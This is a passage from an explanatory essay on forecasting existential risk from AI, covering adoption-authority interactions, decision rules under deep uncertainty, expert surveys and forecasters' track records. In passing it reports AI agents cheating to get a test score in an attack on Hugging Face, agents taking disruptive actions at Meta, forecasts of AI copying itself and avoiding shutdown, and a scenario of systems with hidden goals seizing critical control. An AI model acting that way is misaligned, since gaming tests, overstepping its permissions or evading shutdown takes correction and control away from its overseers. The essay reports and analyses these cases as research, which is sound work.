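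0.4 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.1 points

But perhaps the tool gains authority only when few people have it, because a small group with a secret system faces nobody who can object. The whole 20% then falls in the worst cell:

0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = +0.2 points

The tool now raises existential risk instead of lowering it, although the 20% and the 50% are unchanged. If the tool gained authority only under wide use, the answer would be −0.4.

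In general, if q is the chance that few people have the tool and it gains authority, the expected change in risk is 3q − 0.4 points. The change turns from negative to positive when q passes 13.3%, or two-thirds of the cases in which the tool gains authority. q matters because authority adds six points of risk when few people have the tool but three when many do. If authority added the same amount in both cases, it would be enough to forecast adoption and authority separately.

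Real tools have many more relevant features. Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each feature separately would leave the probabilities of most combinations undetermined.

### Small differences that grow

Early adopters influence later ones, which can turn an accident into a lasting pattern. Suppose one ministry uses a version of a tool that only advises, and another uses a version that acts by itself. Each later ministry copies an existing adopter at random. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, the share of ministries using the acting version eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the first two newcomers copy the acting version, its expected final share rises from 50% to 75%.

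Even a forecaster who knew this rule perfectly could not predict the final share at the start. After a hundred adoptions, the final share will probably be within about ten points of the current one, but by then it is also harder to change.

Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which had more than 20 incompatible track widths before the Civil War. The Union's victory did much to decide which width became the standard, so someone who studied only the engineering could not have predicted the outcome.

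Public resistance can be just as sensitive. Suppose 100 workers might refuse to use an AI system. One will refuse alone, another will join if at least one person has refused, a third if at least two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up refusing. If the second worker instead waits for two people, nobody joins the first. A survey of attitudes would hardly distinguish the two groups. Jedlička cites research on thresholds of this kind to explain why revolutions often surprise even their participants.

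### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast about AI can change what people do with AI, and so change the outcome it predicts. In Jedlička's social singularity, for example, predictions of superhuman AI could prove false because they mobilise people to prevent it. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A general who reads that a rival will soon automate its forces may decide to automate first.

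Warnings about AI have reached politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, note that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated one such warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, which also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. The governor rejected it. These cases show that forecasts influence political debate, but not that they have changed the risk.

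If forecasts influence policy strongly enough, no published forecast can be right. Suppose the risk from a tool is 10% if the government does nothing and 1% if it restricts the tool, and the government acts only on forecasts of 5% or more. A forecast of 10% then leads to restrictions that lower the risk to 1%, while a forecast of 1% leads to no action and leaves the risk at 10%. A successful warning will also look like a false alarm afterwards, which is partly why the response to the PHP flaws was hard to judge.

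It is also unclear what a forecast should assume about people's efforts to stay safe. A reader's comment under a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor compares AI with an asteroid. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction from one would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. We can estimate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody acted, but AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Any estimate of how much a tool changes existential risk has the same problem, because it depends on what people would have done without the tool.

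### Outcomes nobody has imagined

The forecasters in the first example had a complete list of outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can write such a list for advanced AI. When a new drug might harm the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is like, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. For many AI catastrophes, nobody has yet described the harm.

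Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who look only at the first group risk believing that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and separate groups of underwriters to estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. The idea borrows from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an equally detailed scenario, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. If an event happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who has only a chance π of thinking of the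 event without this exercise will miss (1 − π)λξ on average. For example, a $400 billion disaster expected once in 200 years has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, and an analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would miss $1.5 billion of that on average.

Keeping the two groups separate also guards against panic, because an underwriter can decide that a terrifying story is very unlikely. But underwriters can panic too, and they have no real disaster to check their figures against. A detailed scenario, such as a bomb at a named street corner, makes the losses easier to estimate, but a bomb at exactly that corner is extremely unlikely, so somebody still has to add up a vast number of similar attacks elsewhere.

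Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but a power failure could also bring down transport and financial markets. A misaligned AI might deliberately choose a plan that nobody had written down, so they suggest keeping some stories secret. Imagining more disasters leaves fewer unimagined, but nobody can tell how many remain, and people who do the exercise may become overconfident.

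### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that existential risk from AI has no adequate reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. Car insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that whether forecasters have a suitable class of past events to compare with is a matter of degree, since choosing one always takes some judgement. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution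 and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. No comparable theory connects AI progress with politics and human choices.

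Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgement, perhaps by pointing to their record of predicting other things. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record would not reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score higher under a common scoring rule.

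That number is so large mainly because each forecaster gets different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough, or about 1,000 if each had less than a 1% chance. Contest organisers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration more easily than the thought experiment suggests, at least for events with a chance not far below 1%. But skill at predicting events such as bank failures might not carry over to AI.

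Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can prove or disprove these imagined futures in advance, only judge how plausible they are. This is true of the final catastrophe, but researchers can test some of the steps towards it, such as whether users approve dangerous actions or whether agents copy each other's cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. There are many precedents, for example, for how quickly hospitals adopt new technology. But as the first example showed, accurate forecasts of the individual steps aren't enough to forecast the overall outcome unless somebody also knows how the steps combine.

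### Reasons that nobody can weigh

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a difficulty that better data might not solve. She begins with a simple case, helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and could lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. Not helping could also lead to one. We have no reason to think either choice is more likely to produce the dictator, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and we can decide based on the benefit to the old lady.

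The possibilities don't cancel out when we have some reasons to think that one option's long-run effects would be much better, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, but they may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Those later effects could outweigh the lives saved directly.

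Similarly, an AI negotiator might prevent a great war, or it might help a small group make its rule permanent. History supports both expectations, the first through treaties and the second through dictatorships.

This differs from an ordinary lack of data. If a coin may be biased, 50% is a sensible starting estimate because nothing favours either side, and every toss improves it. We already have plenty of evidence about the negotiator, but it is of different kinds, and we might not learn how to balance them by gathering more of each. Odds of 50–50 would not capture this either, because if two options were exactly tied, a small extra benefit should settle the choice. A developer's promise to give some money to a hospital would hardly settle whether to release the negotiator.

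Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the first example, someone who had no idea how authority and narrow use overlap would accept every expected change from −0.4 to +0.2. Greaves considers three rules for choosing in such cases. Applied to whether to release the tool, they give different answers:

- Under the liberal rule, an option is allowed unless another is better on every probability in the set. Both releasing and withholding the tool are allowed.
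- Under the restrictive rule, an option is allowed only if no other is better on any probability in the set. Neither choice is allowed.
- Under the third rule, there is no definite fact about which choice is allowed.

Greaves thinks the last rule is the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but she isn't sure the problem is deep. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to decide. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. The comparison with careers is also less reassuring for existential risk, because people can usually leave a bad job.

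### The case for rough probabilities

Greaves also sets out a sceptical reply, that a rational person must settle on some probabilities and then choose in the usual way. This is a strong reply, because a government that must either release or withhold a tool has to act as if some odds were true. If it releases the tool in the first example to reduce existential risk, it is acting as if q is below 13.3%, and stating that number lets other people challenge it.

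A rough estimate is also often good enough. If one adviser puts q at 1% and another at 5%, they should still make the same choice, because both estimates are below 13.3%. Their disagreement would matter only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of that threshold.

Rough probability estimates are much less useful when the stakes are enormous. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. If nobody can tell which estimate is better, the choice of policy depends on a guess. Some people also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, and then even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

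Even a precise model leaves some guesswork, because it might be wrong. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the model's errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They therefore reject using these estimates to justify restrictions on AI development. They also say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Another reader replies that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on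 those who want to restrict freedom, but someone more worried about irreversible harm could put it on the developers, and no forecast can settle which is right.

Rough probabilities are most useful for exposing assumptions and finding where a decision would change. They are a weak basis for an expensive policy that makes sense under one guess but not another.

### Conditional forecasts and ranges

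A conditional forecast estimates the risk if something else happens, for instance if few people have the tool and it gains authority. Such a forecast can remain correct even if it changes policy. The government that acts at 5% risk could receive two estimates, 10% without restrictions and 1% with them, and both could be right whatever it decided. Separate estimates for each adoption pattern also show which patterns are most dangerous.

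These estimates can't be combined into an overall estimate without the probability of each condition, and each still lacks a good reference class. They can also reflect correlation rather than causation. For example, countries that restrict AI might face more danger than others because governments tend to act when they are already alarmed. A minister deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how restrictions would change the danger.

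Giving a range avoids false precision. A range from −0.4 to +0.2 shows that nobody knows whether the tool helps, and a range entirely below zero would support releasing the tool even without an exact figure. But someone has to choose the ends of the range, and it covers only the outcomes on the list. If the worst cell in the first example were +12 instead of +6, the upper end would rise from +0.2 to +1.4.

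### Choices that do well in many futures

Some researchers would rather look for choices that don't depend on a good forecast. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions in such cases can be counterproductive and even dangerous.

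Suppose the government could also release the tool with legal limits on its authority. These limits would make the tool somewhat less useful and would sometimes fail. The rows below show what would have happened without limits. The figures, again invented, are changes in risk.

| | Release | Release with limits | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only advises, widely used | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Only advises, few have it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
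| Gains authority, widely used | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gains authority, few have it | +6 | +1 | 0 |
| Worst result | +6 | +1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that future. A government that wants the best worst case would withhold the tool, while one that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would release it with limits. Limited release also does well on expected value. With the original 20% and 50%, it lowers the expected risk by 0.55 to 0.65 points, regardless of how authority and narrow use overlap. The government can therefore choose limited release without knowing whether unrestricted release would raise or lower the risk.

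But the two rules disagree about the best choice. A review of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), describes the first rule as often too conservative and finds that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer. The result also depends on which futures are listed. If the list also included a future in which unrestricted release lowered the risk by ten points, perhaps by stopping a fast pandemic, and limited release lowered it by only one, the maximum regret from limited release would become nine points. Unrestricted release would then have the smallest maximum regret.

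Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied this approach to what governments might need in an AI crisis. They drew up 28 scenarios and 65 government capabilities, and rated 13 of the capabilities under several decision rules. Most rules put mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis, and it put containing deployed AI systems first. If the agreement among most rules holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on the odds. The ratings are provisional and come from the small team itself, so the method matters more than the ranking.

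The method leaves out probabilities, but a list with more scenarios of one kind still gives that kind more weight. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this as its main weakness. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism. Explicit weights would correct the imbalance, but somebody would have to forecast which scenarios were more likely.

A government can also wait for evidence. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer or a state agrees in advance what it will do if a dangerous capability appears. It doesn't have to predict when that will happen, but it does have to notice in time and still be able to act. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly recommends testing policies in small pilots and revising them based on the results. Pilots should work well for harms that appear early and can be reversed. They are less suited to accumulated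 power, because a one-year trial of an AI adviser would end long before the officials who could replace it had retired.

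## What have forecasters predicted, and how good is their record?

A government that prepares for many futures still has to decide which dangers to spend money on first, so it will want some idea of the odds. Since 2022, researchers have asked several hundred people for their estimates. One group's typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about one in a thousand, while another's was one in four. Researchers can also now score some of the shorter-term forecasts about AI.

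### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate among 22 people, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. The organisers recruited them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The organisers wanted disagreement, so neither group represents experts in general.

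In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with a large economy would not count, and neither would people gradually losing power while living comfortably.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so debate doesn't fully explain even this small change.

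Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the gap. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it. The participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would cut the estimate to 6.2%. The absence of that news must then raise the estimate to 29.7%, because the weighted average of the two must be 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). At least half of each group had a question about as informative as that.

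But news that changes one person's mind needn't bring two people closer to agreement. One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. Questions about near-term economic effects also did little to narrow disagreement, so even perfect statistics on adoption would probably leave the two groups almost as far apart.

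The two groups agreed that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about four things:

- how soon AI would be far better than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
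- how well society would respond to the danger.

Adoption and accumulated power affect at least the last two. An AI system that already runs laboratories and weapons has fewer obstacles to overcome, and a society that depends on it has fewer ways to respond. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

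The estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, over a thousand years and for a broader set of disasters that included a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics mostly doubted that disaster would come this century. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is partly such a demonstration, though the agents were trying to get a test score, not to survive.

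The study had only 22 participants, and it is better evidence that people are hard to persuade on this subject than evidence of which side is right. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They were about to attend a summit on existential risk, so most presumably already thought the danger was worth their time. They also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% and said that permanent disempowerment might not be bad. Another would not count a future in which people had deliberately handed control to AI that shared many of their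 values.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on the project, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked the panel about a disaster in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. Respondents gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

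| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse caused by AI | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned specialists | 2023 | The same | 20% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI causes over 10% of people to die | 2% |
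| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |

These rows don't show a trend, because the people and the questions both changed. If a pandemic killed a billion people but survivors rebuilt, it would count under the panel's question but not under those put to the other two groups. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would count only under the safety leaders' question.

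The panel's experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much less likely. With rapid progress, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves roughly 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, they attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If that 30% amounts to 2 percentage points, the total is about 7, which again leaves about 5 for other causes. This inference is rough, because subtracting one median from another can mislead, and some respondents thought that AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe.

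The two scenarios differ in what AI can do, but the panel was not asked to consider differences in who has it or how much authority it gains. On a separate question more closely related to the accumulation of power, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress were rapid.

Combining the 2% and the 10% requires a probability for each scenario, which the panel may never have supplied. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the Institute misdescribed a question about rapid progress. The Institute asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, but it published the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should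 answer 20% despite thinking rapid progress has no chance.

Some surveys don't ask respondents for a percentage. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of the national security professionals surveyed put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as high as the most they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because someone who sees a 2% risk and would tolerate 1% gives the same answer as someone who sees 40% and would tolerate 30%.

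### Too low on capability

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the best available record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions whose outcomes were known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000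 tonnes, while the median forecast was 320,000 among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts.

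Mathematics has produced larger surprises since then. In November 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that someone would solve the next of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, in September 2031. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, within 88 hours of starting on 28 August 2026. For another, the Riemann hypothesis, the median forecast had been December 2059, though only 21 people had made one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026, 33 years before that date, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with Claude.

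Even forecasts for the same year can go out of date almost immediately. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Selected software defenders had been using that model since early April. The experts' forecast for December was therefore close to what an existing model could already do, though its result had not been published when the survey began.

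### Too high on use

Predictions about what people will do with AI have sometimes erred in the other direction, by overestimating how many workers it would replace. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news bearing on old predictions, cites an August 2026 report on the forecast that computers would replace radiologists. AI has changed radiologists' work, but hospitals still employ them. The site also describes Meta's abandoned plan to rebuild itself around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%. While the plan was under way, agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions".

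A forecast that seems wrong about how much AI would be used may also have been wrong about what AI could do. For example, a system that reads scans perfectly still can't do a radiologist's whole job, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors. To tell these errors apart, forecasters need to ask separately whether a system could do the work and whether people allow it to.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, often mix capability with adoption. The safety leaders surveyed in February gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone adopted it. The Institute's experts gave 2050, but for a system already on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and that most of the panel agreed was AGI. The 17-year gap therefore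 reflects differences in the questions as well as in the people who answered them.

Such small details can also decide whether a forecast counts as right. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

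If forecasters generally underestimate AI capabilities and overestimate adoption, the period in which developers have powerful systems and most hospitals and ministries do not will last longer than they predict. That would be bad for defences that depend on wide adoption. But the evidence that forecasters overestimate adoption is much weaker than the evidence that they underestimate capabilities. It consists of a few conspicuous failed predictions, while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within three years.

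### What executives expect

Business executives are well placed to predict how their own firms will use AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues around the end of 2025, about nine in ten said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Across the four countries surveyed, that cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028.

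These effects would have to come mainly from existing users making deeper use of AI, because the executives expected the share of firms using it to rise only from 69% to 75%. To produce an average gain of 1.4%, each firm would need to gain just under 2% if three-quarters of firms benefited equally, or 14% if only a tenth did. Even a gain of just under 2% over three years, which seems modest, would be a sharp break from what most of these firms had experienced.

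The lack of results so far doesn't prove the executives wrong. As with electricity in factories, a slow success and a disappointment would look the same at first. Yotzov and colleagues also argue that AI is changing too fast to extrapolate safely, and that knowledge about its effects is spread among people who each understand one part of the economy. Asking thousands of executives about their own firms is a sensible way to collect that knowledge, but it won't help if their answers all come from the same optimistic articles.

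Executives can also make their predictions come true, because those who expect AI to replace staff may stop hiring before AI can do their jobs. American employees, who have less control over hiring, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Nobody can score either forecast until about the end of 2028. Even an accurate forecast would be weak evidence about existential risk, since a firm can become more productive without giving AI authority over anything dangerous.

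### Five British futures without odds

The British government has chosen to plan with scenarios that carry no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds them from six uncertainties:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves and what limits it.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries have the best systems, and how close open-weight models come to them.
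- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how well malicious people exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards or fight over the technology.

Officials first drew up scenarios of this kind in 2023, using five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They threw out those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 edition rates each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and combines them into five new scenarios.

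| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Use and control | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Wide use, but often with little access or autonomy | Small economic gains; defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many countries and companies compete; open models nearly match the best | Wider opportunity; attackers generally outpace defenders |
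| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work; allies share safety standards | An economic boom and many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Businesses remove people from most tasks | Heavy job losses; profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | The United States controls access and races China | Systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems |

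The first two rows come close to isolating the effect of adoption. Open Frontier has the same capability rating as Slow Burn, but AI is more widely available and people use it more. Open Frontier ends with rogue systems and widespread malicious use. This illustrates how adoption could change the risk, but it isn't evidence that adoption would do so, because officials and their advisers wrote the outcomes.

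The 2026 edition separates labour displacement from adoption, since a country could use a lot of AI without losing many jobs. It also moves limits such as scarce computing power under capability, and adds Augmented Growth to better balance risks and benefits. Officials rewrote the rest because so much had changed. The 2023 scenarios were not published until April 2025. Between March 2024 and February 2026, METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes to 12 hours.

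The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely its five scenarios are. It argues that more data and calculation can't remove uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The scenarios also overlap, since the future could begin as one and turn into another, so their probabilities would not necessarily add up to 100%. They leave out any response from the British government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for the Take-Off scenario would therefore assume that the government did nothing new.

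The drawback is that ministers get no help in deciding how much to spend on each danger. Another important limitation is that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will bring more adoption, which the Office acknowledges might not happen. For example, none of the five scenarios fits well with a company keeping an extremely powerful model for its own research.

Scenarios can turn out to be wrong even if they aren't assigned probabilities. In the most cautious British scenario, which has the lowest capability rating, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. Less than three months after the scenarios were published, OpenAI's agents had solved the fluid flow problem, so that scenario may already be out of date, at least in mathematics.

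### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems have quickly become much better at forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. The gap narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 93% of the time.

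The best human forecasters may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Choosing the right bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

Other comparisons suggest the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the Institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock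 Among the Machines* that AI probably couldn't compete with the best human forecasters a year earlier but is close to them now.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has the opposite interest and disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it describes a case in which superforecasters rightly ignored dramatic news about the US Federal Reserve, and argues that an AI system tied to market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. It also points out that the Metaculus contests use only short-term questions.

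That objection matters most for existential risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over time, and another puts it at 0.12%. For any three months, the first should give a chance of about 0.07% and the second about 0.0004%. Nearly every quarter will pass without a catastrophe, so their scores will hardly differ. A bot could therefore win every quarterly contest for years, whichever of the two long-term estimates it produced.

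Results from the 2022 tournament fit this reasoning. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so picking the most accurate people would not have settled who was right about 2100. There is no obvious reason picking the most accurate bots would do better. A bot can also look up market prices and past frequencies for many short-term questions, but for existential risk it would find mainly arguments people have already written. Its answer might depend on whose arguments it had read.

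AI forecasters could be more useful for predicting the steps along the way, such as how soon hospitals will adopt a tool for detecting outbreaks, or whether a ministry will let an agent act without approval. People can check those answers within a few years. A bot can also answer thousands of conditional questions, including what would happen if a tool gained authority while only a few people had access to it. No human panel has time to consider every combination of conditions. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years view existential risk differently from those who don't.
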